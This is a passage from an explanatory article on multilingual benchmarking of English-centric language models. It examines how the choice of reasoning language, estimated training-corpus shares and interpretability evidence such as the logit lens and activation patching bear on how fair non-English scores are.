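# Prompt language and the fairness of multilingual benchmark scores for English-centric language models

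## The argument that low scores in other languages may mislead

Most large language models are trained mainly on English text. Multilingual benchmarks test them on a fixed set of questions with known answers, put in several languages, and scores usually drop outside English. Many models do better on questions in other languages, such as Japanese, when the evaluator tells them to work through the questions in English. Some researchers infer that part of the drop comes from how evaluators run the test, so a low Japanese score may understate what the model can do.

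*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) describes how s1, a family of models that write out long reasoning before they answer, handled a school maths problem in Japanese. In the problem, a robe needs two rolls of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total number of rolls. By default, s1 reasoned in English. It quoted the Japanese phrase about the white fibre, worked out that "half" referred to the blue, and added 2 and 1 to get 3. When the researchers forced it to reason in Japanese, it also reached 3, but it went back over the wording several times and twice suggested 2.5 rolls as a possible answer before settling on 3 again.

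Both routes end at the right answer, so this problem would not change a score, but the routes can give different scores over a whole benchmark. MGSM consists of 250 grade-school mathematics problems that professionals translated from English into ten other languages. The 14-billion-parameter version of s1 solved 94.4% of the English originals. It solved 82.0% of the Japanese problems when it reasoned in Japanese and 83.6% when it reasoned in English. For Swahili, it solved 44.4% when it reasoned in Swahili and 59.6% when it reasoned in English. The Swahili difference is 38 problems. The Japanese difference is only four problems (1.6 points), which is less than the standard error of a single score at that level (about 2.4 points), so it is weak evidence.

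A model has usually seen far more worked reasoning in English than in Japanese or Swahili, so its reasoning may be more reliable in English. But to reason in English about a Swahili question, the model has to translate the question, and it can lose a detail in doing so. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, call such errors "Lost in Translation".

### Where the preference for English could come from

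Developers train a language model in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses nearly all the text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts its internal weights to improve the predictions. A language's corpus share is its percentage of the pre-training text. A low-resource language has little digital text available for training.

Few developers publish how much of their training data is in each language. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for estimating how well models cover other languages, cites figures for two well-known models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training data for Meta's 2023 model of that name was 89.70% English. Another 8.38% was classed as "unknown", a category that is partly program code. German came next with 0.17%, and Japanese had 0.10%.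 English therefore made up about 98% of the text whose language the detection software could identify. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives 93% English by word count, a figure that *MEXA* reports as more than 92%.

Both models are now old. For the later Llama 3, *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) puts the multilingual part of the training data at 8%, and *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates that newer open-weight models still lean heavily towards English. A small share can also be a large amount of text, since a tenth of a percent of a corpus this size is still a lot of Japanese.

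Kargaran and colleagues call a model English-centric when most of its pre-training text is English. Yong and colleagues call s1 English-centric because its reasoning examples were all in English. The argument about corpus share depends on the first meaning.

Those reasoning examples belong to the second stage, post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Post-training uses much less text, but it can determine which language a model reasons in. For example, s1 started as Qwen2.5, a multilingual model from the Chinese company Alibaba that answers Japanese questions in Japanese. After its developers fine-tuned it on just 1,000 English examples, it reasoned almost entirely in English.

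### What an evaluator can change

A test item can involve three languages, and the evaluator can set each of them:

- The question language is the language of the test item itself.
- The instruction language is the language of the directions around it, such as "solve this step by step".
- The reasoning language is the language in which the model writes its chain of thought, the intermediate steps before the answer.

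"Prompt language" covers the evaluator's choice of the last two. Native reasoning means reasoning in the question's language. English-pivot reasoning means reasoning in English about a question in another language.

Experiments often change two of these at once. To get Japanese reasoning, Yong and colleagues also translated the general instructions into Japanese. Saji and colleagues kept the instructions in English and changed only the words naming the reasoning language, although they too started the reasoning with a short phrase in that language.

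Models often ignore a request to reason in a particular language. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, asked a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to think in Japanese about competition mathematics problems written in Japanese. A language detector classed about 80% of the resulting reasoning as Chinese and 9% as Japanese. Across eleven languages, starting the model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language raised the average share of reasoning in that language from 46% to 98%, but lowered average accuracy from 26% to 17%. A score from a Japanese prompt may therefore not measure reasoning in Japanese, and an evaluator has to check the output to know.

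The question can also be translated into English, in one of two ways. In self-translation, the tested model translates the question and then answers its own version, so it still has to read the Japanese. With a supplied translation, the English comes from a person, a dataset or another system, and the model does not have to read the Japanese.

Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, the paper that introduced MGSM, compared several of these arrangements on GPT-3 and on Google's PaLM. Their sample problem has Roger start with five tennis balls and buy two cans of three. In the direct condition the model writes only "11". In the others it first writes out that two cans make six balls and that five plus six is eleven, in the question's language or in English. The Japanese results, with the English originals for comparison, were:

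| Condition | Question the model receives | Reasoning | GPT-3 (%) | PaLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Japanese | none | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| Native reasoning | Japanese | Japanese | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| English-pivot reasoning | Japanese | English | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| Supplied translation (Google Translate) | English | English | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| English original | English | English | 53.6 | 62.4 |

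With native reasoning, GPT-3 falls 27.6 points short of its English score. English-pivot reasoning wins back 6.4 of them. That is the recoverable gap, the part of a language's shortfall that disappears when only the prompt language changes:

recoverable gap = (score with English-pivot reasoning) − (score with native reasoning), on the same questions.

For PaLM, the recoverable gap is 9.6 points out of 22.4. The supplied translation raises GPT-3's score by another 12.4 points, but these don't count towards the recoverable gap because the input is no longer in Japanese.

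### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The pre-training corpora of most large language models are mostly English. (Empirical.)
2. A model reasons best in the languages that are common in its corpus. (Empirical, and a claim about cause.)
3. A test that imposes another language therefore measures the model below its best. (An inference from step 2.)
4. Changing the prompt language while keeping the questions can reveal the difference. (Empirical: the score either moves or it doesn't.)

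Step 1 is reasonably well supported, given how little developers disclose. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is less secure than it looks. The Llama 2 paper more or less assumes step 2, inferring from the mostly English training data that the model "will perform best for English-language use cases". Results from Saji and colleagues offer support for it. They made several open-weight models reason in the question's language and found that accuracy was highest in English, still strong in languages with plenty of text, and lower in low-resource ones.

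Shi and colleagues found no strong correlation between PaLM's scores in different languages and those languages' shares of its training corpus. Thai made up 0.04% of the corpus and Japanese 0.38%, yet when PaLM reasoned in the language of the question, it solved 52.8% of the Thai problems and 40.0% of the Japanese ones. The s1 results don't closely follow corpus share either. The base model of s1 had a great deal of Chinese in pre-training, but on Chinese questions s1 did no better reasoning in Chinese (89.2%) than in English (89.6%) or Russian (90.8%). Averaged over all question languages, its accuracy was between about 81% and 84% for most reasoning languages, but dropped to 71.5% for Telugu and 67.3% for Swahili. A language seems to work badly for reasoning when its corpus share is below some minimum, rather than getting steadily better as its share rises.

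The cause of the English advantage is also open to dispute. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) attributes it to the abundance of English training data made specifically for reasoning. Developers add much of this data in post-training. If this explanation is right, the advantage could have little to do with the corpus shares in step 1. The practical conclusion in steps 3 and 4 might still hold, since it requires only that the model reasons better in English, but the explanation and the remedy would change.

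Step 3 follows only if the test is meant to measure the model at its best. An evaluator may have other aims, and researchers disagree about whether English instructions belong in a test of another language.

As for step 4, changing the prompt language can reveal only the losses that the prompt language causes. In the s1 figures, the model scored 94.4% on English questions whether it reasoned in English or Japanese, so reasoning in Japanese does not seem to have lowered its score. Its score fell when the questions were in Japanese, and reasoning in English recovered little of the loss. An evaluator who changed only the prompt language would see only a small change in the score and might wrongly conclude that the low Japanese score was a fair measure of the model's mathematical ability.

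The gain also depends on the model and the task. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that English reasoning matched or beat native reasoning on MGSM and IndoMMLU, a set of Indonesian exam questions. The benefit was clearer on IndoMMLU, and frontier models needed English less than open-weight models did.

### Task ability and language ability

*DeepSEA* interprets its result in two ways. One is that English reasoning may relieve a linguistic bottleneck, which suggests that the native-language score was too low. The other is that the result shows the models are less capable when people ask in other languages, which suggests that the score was accurate. Both interpretations can be right, because "capable" can refer to a model's underlying ability or to how well it performs in the language people use.

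Task ability is what a model can solve when the language of the problem is no obstacle, while language ability is how well it understands, reasons in and writes a given language. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2024) draw a closely related distinction in *The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models*. They argue that evaluators who mix English into their prompts usually do so to raise task performance, which is a different goal from furthering language understanding. English then serves as an interface to the model rather than as a natural language. The two goals conflict most when the test is about the language itself. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) takes up their objection for grammar tests, where a better score under English prompts is poor evidence that the model knows the grammar.

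A model can be good at one part of language ability and bad at another. *Getting More from Less* (2024) treats writing in a language and understanding problems in it as separate challenges, and its experiments mostly use English output to keep the two apart. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) uses a model to sort wrong answers into failures of linguistic understanding, logic and arithmetic. For both systems it examined, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, failures of linguistic understanding were at least seven times as common in Japanese as in English.

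The model s1 scores 44.4% on Swahili problems when it reasons in Swahili. This greatly understates its ability to do the arithmetic, since it solves 94.4% of the same problems in English. But the score is accurate as a measure of how well the model handles school mathematics in Swahili. The 59.6% it scores when reasoning in English measures how well it reads Swahili when it can think in English, so that figure can't replace the 44.4% for someone who wants to know how well the model reasons in Swahili.

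Mixing these up wastes money and time. A developer who takes a low Japanese score for weak mathematics may pay for more mathematics training when the model's problem is reading Japanese. A developer who looks only at scores with English reasoning may stop noticing the language problem, and Takase and Honda argue that the ease of raising scores with English reasoning leaves limited incentive to add other languages to the training data. A company buying a model for a Swahili tutoring service needs a score that reflects how its pupils will use the model, so 59.6% is the wrong figure for the contract if they will read the working as well as the answer.

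Speakers of other languages have the most at stake, particularly in poorer countries. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) notes that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have little presence online. A correct answer with English reasoning still helps such a speaker, but Qi and colleagues point out that people can use the reasoning to check a model only if they can read it. Reasoning in the speaker's own language can also take more computation. For s1, Swahili reasoning took about 3.5 times as much as French on the same problems.

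## Comparisons of released models with different training corpora

If a model reasons best in the languages that are common in its training corpus, models with different corpora should do best in different languages. A model trained on a lot of Chinese, for example, should gain from reasoning in Chinese. Testing this requires knowing each language's share of the corpus, which few developers publish. In May 2026, Takase and Honda, of the Japanese company CyberAgent, estimated these shares from text that the models produced.

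### Estimating a corpus from a model's output

A language model given only the marker that begins a text produces text resembling its training data. Takase and Honda had each model do this 100,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and identified the language of each result with fastText, a language-detection program. They used the percentage of results in Japanese to estimate the Japanese share of each model's training corpus.

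Meta published the shares for Llama 2, so they could check the method there. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of languages, such as German and Japanese, and count how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order and how many in opposite orders. Then:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

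Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The estimates for the two sizes of Llama 2 tested gave 0.77 and 0.80 against Meta's figures. Ties aside, 0.80 means that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs. With other random seeds the larger model gave 0.70 and 0.71, so the 0.80 may be slightly high by chance. The method also did reasonably well on two model families with public corpora, giving 0.71 for OLMo and 0.61 to 0.63 for LLM-jp-3, from Japan's National Institute of Informatics.

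A rank correlation tests only the order of the languages, so an estimate could get the order right and the percentages badly wrong. For Llama 3.1, the percentages look sound. The method gives 92.3% English, which leaves 7.7% for everything else, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, reports that multilingual text makes up 8% of tokens.

The estimated language shares look less sound for LLM-jp-3. The estimate is 63.4% English and 36.4% Japanese, but the pre-training datasets listed by LLM-jp, the model's developer, total about 1,007 billion tokens of Japanese and 950 billion of English, or 49% and 46% of the corpus. The difference may arise because the method counts texts regardless of length, rather than tokens. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) notes that the published shares for Llama 2 and GPT-3 also count documents. LLM-jp's English data includes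 83 billion tokens from the discussion site Reddit, while its Japanese data includes 237 billion from PDFs. If the English documents are shorter on average, English could have the larger share of documents even though Japanese has more tokens.

### Scores by reasoning language

The table lists the estimated shares and MGSM scores, all as percentages. The scores are averages over the English originals and ten translations. Takase and Honda set the reasoning language by putting six worked examples in the prompt, each with a question in the test language and a solution in the intended reasoning language. Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, and Sarashina comes from the Japanese company SB Intuitions. The shares for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, roughly approximate those of the web as a whole.

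| Model | English share | Chinese share | Japanese share | Score, English reasoning | Score, Chinese reasoning | Score, Japanese reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 66.2 | 54.9 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77.7 | 16.2 | 0.8 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 83.0 |
| Sarashina2.2 3B | 73.7 | 2.0 | 21.3 | 46.2 | 39.2 | 41.7 |
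| LLM-jp-3.1 13B | 63.4 | 0.1 | 36.4 | 43.7 | 38.6 | 49.2 |
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | – | – | – |

The shares for Qwen, Gemma and LLM-jp come from smaller models in the same families, so they are accurate only if each developer used a similar mix for the larger models.

English has the largest estimated share of the training corpus for all six models, but it gives the best score for only four. Qwen2.5 did best in Chinese and LLM-jp did best in Japanese. Each of these languages is frequent in the model's training corpus, so the table fits the idea that models do well in a frequent language better than the idea that they do best in the most frequent one. Sarashina's result fits both ideas, since it did best in English even though its corpus also contains a lot of Japanese.

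LLM-jp is a doubtful exception, however, because Japanese is the largest language in its training data by its developers' token count. The evidence that the largest training language isn't always the best one to reason in therefore comes mostly from Qwen2.5, where Chinese reasoning beat English reasoning for eight of the eleven question languages, by as much as 10 points for Swahili, but did worse for Telugu and Bengali. *CoT-X* (2025) offers some indirect support, having tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on a Japanese medical exam in three languages. The models averaged 55.3% on a Chinese translation, 51.4% on an English one and 51.2% on the Japanese original. But that comparison changed the language of the questions, and the Chinese advantage shrank in the larger models.

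Comparing only Chinese with Japanese gives better evidence for the weaker idea. The language with the larger share of the training data gets the higher score, which is Chinese in Llama, Gemma and both Qwen models, and Japanese in Sarashina and LLM-jp. So the result can't be due to Chinese being a better language for arithmetic in general. However, the differences are small for Gemma (1.8 points) and Qwen3 (1.9 points).

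The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on MGSM's 250 problems, that is about 2.5 points, so a 95% range extends about 5 points either way. The averages in the table are more precise because each covers eleven versions of the test, but less precise than averages over 2,750 separate problems, because the versions translate the same 250 problems. Their standard error is probably between 0.8 and 2.5 points. Llama's 11-point advantage for English over Chinese is well outside that range, while Qwen3's 1.3-point difference could easily be chance. Qwen2.5's 3.3-point advantage for Chinese falls between these two cases.

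On the Japanese questions, which matter most to anyone scoring a Japanese test, the benefit of reasoning in English doesn't follow the share of Japanese in the training corpus. Sarashina, with an estimated 21.3% Japanese, solved 68.4% of them when it reasoned in English and 60.4% when it reasoned in Japanese. Qwen2.5, with 0.8% Japanese, solved 71.2% in English and 76.0% in Japanese. This is the opposite of what one would expect from their corpus shares. Each difference could be partly due to chance, but the results give an evaluator little reason to choose a model's prompt language based on its training corpus.

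LLM-jp solved 57.2% of the English originals when it reasoned in English, 61.2% in Chinese and 77.6% in Japanese. English is nearly half of its corpus and Chinese is a fraction of a percent, so corpus share can't explain why English came last. Post-training might explain it, since the model may have learned to write out solutions mainly in Japanese. Nine of the eleven datasets listed for its supervised fine-tuning are entirely Japanese, and the name of one of those nine indicates problems in logic, mathematics and coding.

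Takase and Honda also suggest the reverse, that strong results with English reasoning are a sign of a corpus with a lot of English. That doesn't follow if post-training can produce the same pattern.

### Adding Japanese text to an existing model

Continual pre-training allows a closer comparison because the starting model is the same. Japanese developers often continue training a model such as Llama on more Japanese text before fine-tuning it to follow instructions. Swallow, one such model, is Llama 3.1 8B trained on another 210 billion Japanese tokens, on top of the estimated 274 billion in its original training data.

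The extra Japanese training changed which reasoning languages worked well. Averaged over all the question languages, Llama scored higher when reasoning in Chinese than in Japanese (54.9% against 50.8%), while Swallow scored higher in Japanese (53.0% against 47.2%), as the idea of a frequent language predicts. But English remained the best reasoning language for both models. On the Japanese questions, reasoning in English beat reasoning in Japanese by 5.6 points before the extra training and 6.4 points after. Jinnai, who trained a similarly adapted version of Qwen3 to reason in Japanese, also found that the model could at best match strong models reasoning in English.

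A single score can misrepresent an adapted model's mathematical ability. The company ABEJA trained Qwen2.5 32B further on 70 billion tokens of Japanese. Its score on the Japanese MGSM problems then fell from 76.0% to 32.8% when it reasoned in Japanese, but rose from 71.2% to 83.2% when it reasoned in English. Takase and Honda don't explain the drop, which could come from the model's Japanese reasoning or from how it formats its answers.

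They mainly wanted to know whether continual pre-training saves money. They measured training compute as the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens, and compared it with Japanese scores on two kinds of test. Scores on mathematics and general exam questions rose with the logarithm of total compute, whatever language the text was in, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of points. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the compute used on Japanese text.

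On NIILC, a set of Japanese encyclopedia-style questions, the 3-billion-parameter Sarashina scored 52.0%, while the instruction-tuned, 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 26.8%. On Japanese MGSM, with reasoning in Japanese, Qwen2.5 scored 76.0% and Sarashina scored 60.4%.

The adapted models fell roughly on the same line as models trained from scratch, so a given amount of Japanese training produced about the same cultural knowledge either way. Takase and Honda conclude that continual pre-training has no cost advantage. The lines explain only 60% of the variation in the mathematics and exam scores and 57% in the cultural scores, and the comparison covers only Japanese and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

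An older study had already found much the same division. Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, tested 35 models on 19 Japanese and English benchmarks. They used only base models, which have had no instruction tuning, to keep post-training out of the comparison. Scores on the Japanese MGSM problems had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on GSM8K, the English set that MGSM's problems come from. (This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line.)

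Saito and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find a few factors, or combinations of the 19 scores, that account for most of the variation. One factor raised nearly all the scores and correlated at 0.916 with the logarithm of the computation spent on English text. Another mainly raised scores for knowledge of Japan and translation into Japanese. It correlated at 0.779 with computation spent on Japanese and only 0.164 with computation spent on English.

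These correlations suggest that low Japanese scores in different subjects may have different causes. A model with a poor Japanese mathematics score may well be able to do the mathematics but have trouble with the language, while a model with a poor score on Japanese history probably never learned the history. The correlations don't show that Japanese users get equal results, because the correlation between Japanese and English scores would still be perfect if every model scored exactly 20 points lower in Japanese. They also don't show that English text in particular builds general ability, since the correlation with total computation was slightly higher, at 0.938.

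### Comparing languages within a model

Other studies compare a single model's scores across many languages. Most have to use Common Crawl in place of the model's real corpus, and it can be a poor substitute. Takase and Honda found that Russian makes up 9.8% of their Common Crawl sample but an estimated 0.4% of Llama 3.1's corpus.

Even so, scores are closely related to a language's share of web text when the task tests the language itself. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the translation company RWS, scored how much meaning survived when more than 50 models translated English sentences into 29 languages and back. Quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share. Low-resource languages scored much lower, though the gap has been shrinking with successive model releases.

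Grammar shows a similar pattern. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* measures how often a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. Averaged over the largest base model in each of six families, accuracy was 65% for languages with at most 10 million tokens in Common Crawl, 83% for the next group, 94% for the one after that and 98% for the seven languages with the most tokens. The gains flatten once a language has a few billion tokens.

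In mathematics, a larger share of Common Crawl hardly seems to help languages other than English. Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, used DeepL to translate five English benchmarks into 20 other European languages. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, scored 74% in German, which has 5.47% of Common Crawl, 76% in Estonian, which has 0.14%, and 81% in Swedish, which has 0.63%. English was well ahead at 87%. Across the 20 other languages, the Spearman rank correlation between share and score is a little under 0.2 for GSM8K, compared with about 0.9 for HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

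English doesn't always score highest, either. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, gave three models short comprehension questions in twelve languages. One question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, given the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 82% of the time in English, 94% in Spanish and 92% in Catalan. DeepSeek-V3 scored 75% in English and 93% in Italian. xAI's Grok-3 did equally well in English and several other languages. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of each language is in their training data, but it is hard to believe that GPT-4o learned from more Catalan than English.

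All three models had their lowest or near-lowest scores in Japanese, at 51% to 59%, while Japanese speakers scored 98%. These questions need almost no reasoning beyond understanding the sentence, so trouble understanding Japanese can by itself account for much of a low score.

*Language Ranker* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is an early source for the claim that models perform better in languages with a larger share of the training corpus, but its evidence is weak. The paper measures how similar a model's internal representation of a sentence is to its representation of the English translation. In Llama 2, the similarity was 0.72 for German, which makes up 0.17% of the training corpus, and 0.24 for Kannada, which makes up 0.01% or less. The paper describes the correlation with corpus share as strong but gives no coefficient and lists only eight languages. It also measures similarity to English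 rather than performance. On multiple-choice science questions, Llama 2 scored 27% in German and 30% in Telugu, both close to guessing.

### What else varies with corpus share

Languages with a large share of the corpus often have other advantages too, such as being related to English. Thellmann and colleagues point out that Llama did at least as well in Swedish and Romanian as in Polish on all five benchmarks, although Polish has about three times their share of Common Crawl. In *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of corpus share from that of distance from English, using Llama 2's published shares and several measures of distance, including grammar, spelling and ancestry. Both mattered. For Llama 2, distance had more than twice the effect of share on how well a sentence survived translation into another language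 and back. For GPT-4, share had the larger effect, but they had to use GPT-3's shares as a stand-in. Distance mattered less for languages with plenty of training text.

A language's distance from English may affect scores partly through its writing system. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked five reasoning models about local facts that probably appear in only one or a few languages. After adjusting for how well each model reads the language of the question, they found that models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question was in the same script as the language the fact came from. They detected no further effect of sharing a language or language family. The script barrier remained even though the models nearly always reasoned in English. These tests cover factual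 recall, and the result may not carry over to arithmetic. Japanese and Chinese differ from English in both script and share of the training data, so it is hard to say which is responsible for a low score.

Post-training also affects a model's ability in some languages more than in others. According to *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, post-training reduced Gemma 3 27B's above-chance grammar accuracy by about 7% in the seven largest languages and about 21% in the smallest ones, though the second figure is uncertain. The loss also varied widely between model families. A comparison of two released models therefore partly reflects differences in post-training, which developers seldom describe in detail.

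The kind of text in each language matters as well as the amount. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a corpus of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Since mathematics and multilingual text are separate categories, the Japanese share of the mathematics may be well below the 1.8% estimated for Japanese overall. If so, a lack of worked mathematics in Japanese could explain Llama's weakness in Japanese reasoning. Comparing released models can't settle this, because their developers changed the amount and kind of text together. A proper test would need models that differ only in the mix of languages in their training data.

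## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have also studied what a model computes between reading a question and writing its answer. If a model trained mostly on English internally converts a Japanese question into something close to English, that might explain why it often does better when it writes its reasoning in English. Most of this work uses the logit lens, a technique the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020.

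### How the logit lens works

A language model processes text in layers. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 and the largest has 80. For each token of the prompt the model keeps a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the end of the prompt to predict the next token, in two steps:

1. It multiplies the vector h by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix U. This gives a score, z = Uh, for every token in its vocabulary.
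2. It turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token is exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all tokens.

The vector has the same number of entries after every layer, so researchers can take it from a middle layer and apply both steps early. The result is a rough guide to what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" with its translation left blank. At the last layer, the most likely token was the correct answer, 花. At several earlier layers, it was "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

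### English in the middle layers of Llama 2

The claim that English-centric models pass through English when processing other languages comes from Wendler and colleagues. They used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could directly read the probabilities of both the Chinese word and its translation. The model had to translate a word into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word or fill in a blank (a cloze task). The English version of one cloze item describes something that "is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens".

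In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply and fell, and that of the Chinese word overtook it near the end. All three sizes of Llama 2 followed this pattern.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 hold "not English but concepts". They think these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English, but they don't go as far as concluding that it translates the question into English. They measured how closely each vector lines up with the vectors for actual tokens, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. In the middle layers of the largest model the score was only about 20%, so most of the vector's content had nothing to do with the next word, and the logit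 lens can't detect it.

The tokenizer's vocabulary may also matter. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose as early as that of English. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones, and the models seemed to rely less on English as an intermediate step when a language had its own tokens for whole words.

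### Models trained on more Japanese

If the English stage comes from the training corpus, a model trained on more Japanese should show more Japanese in its middle layers. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three 13-billion-parameter models with 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. One of the models was an older Swallow than the Llama 3.1 version discussed above. Its developers trained Llama 2 on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. Japanese therefore makes up about 4% of the model's total training data, including Llama 2's original two trillion tokens.

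| Model | Japanese share of all training text | Internal language, Japanese input | Internal language, French or Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1% | English | English |
| Swallow | about 4% | English and Japanese | English and Japanese, with more English |
| LLM-jp | 50% | Japanese | More English for French, more Japanese for Chinese |

LLM-jp's middle layers contained almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or filled in Japanese blanks. When it worked with French and Chinese, they contained more English or more Japanese, depending on which was closer to the output language. Swallow didn't follow this pattern when translating between French and Chinese, as its middle layers contained more Japanese when the output was French. Zhong and colleagues suspect that Swallow's training data included French–Chinese word pairs, but they couldn't check.

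The published version of the study, *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), extends the test to eight models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Four began as English-centric models and were trained further in the new language, and most of these still relied mainly on English. The other four were trained on a mix of languages from the start and mainly used their specialised language, with little English. Lucie, the French model, sometimes favoured English words, possibly because many English words are also French words. Jais, the Arabic model, had twice as much English as Arabic in its corpus. GPT-4 translated the Arabic test items and nobody checked them, but if the Jais result is sound, a language can become the main internal one without being the largest in the corpus, which agrees with the maths scores of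 Qwen2.5.

The preprint concludes that the training corpus mostly determines the internal language. The three Japanese comparisons support this, but the models also differ in vocabulary, from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to about 97,000 in LLM-jp. Llama 2 splits many Japanese characters into several tokens. Zhong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of a word's successive tokens, so a word split into many tokens can get a low probability even if the model favours it. This may explain some of the missing Japanese in Llama 2.

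Other comparisons suggest the same. *OpenSeal* (2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter models from one project on a Chinese cloze task. English dominated the middle layers of both, but generally less so in the model trained on a multilingual mix than in the one trained only on parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar had four models write sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. The training mix can't explain all of these differences, because Mixtral and Llama 3.1 also differed in French and German, and both were trained on plenty of text in those languages.

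Jinnai found that Qwen3 turned to English in earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese did, but treated this as only suggestive. The method could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese because the two share many characters.

Post-training seems to affect a model's internal language less than its scores. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, expected instruction tuning to push models towards English because its examples are often less multilingual than the pre-training text. They found little systematic shift.

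### English words or shared concepts

Researchers still disagree about what the English stage is. Schut and colleagues argue that models make their main choices of meaning in a space centred on English. Others argue that the middle layers hold concepts common to all languages, which decode most easily as English words. The logit lens can't settle this because it only reads a model's intermediate vectors without changing them, so both sides have also altered those vectors to see how the output changes.

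Schut and colleagues made steering vectors for 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. To steer a model towards writing about love, for example, one subtracts its vector for "hate" from its vector for "love" and adds the result while the model is writing. The English vectors generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. If the concepts were fully language-neutral, vectors from any language should work about equally well. The effect of English also depended on the kind of word. As Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English inside the model, while small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not.

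Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, copied vectors from one prompt into another, a method called activation patching. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate the German for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last vector of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

- Up to layer 11, the copy changed nothing, and the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese.
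- From about layer 12 to layer 16, it wrote "limone", which is "lemon" in Italian.
- After that, it wrote "libro", which is "book" in Italian.

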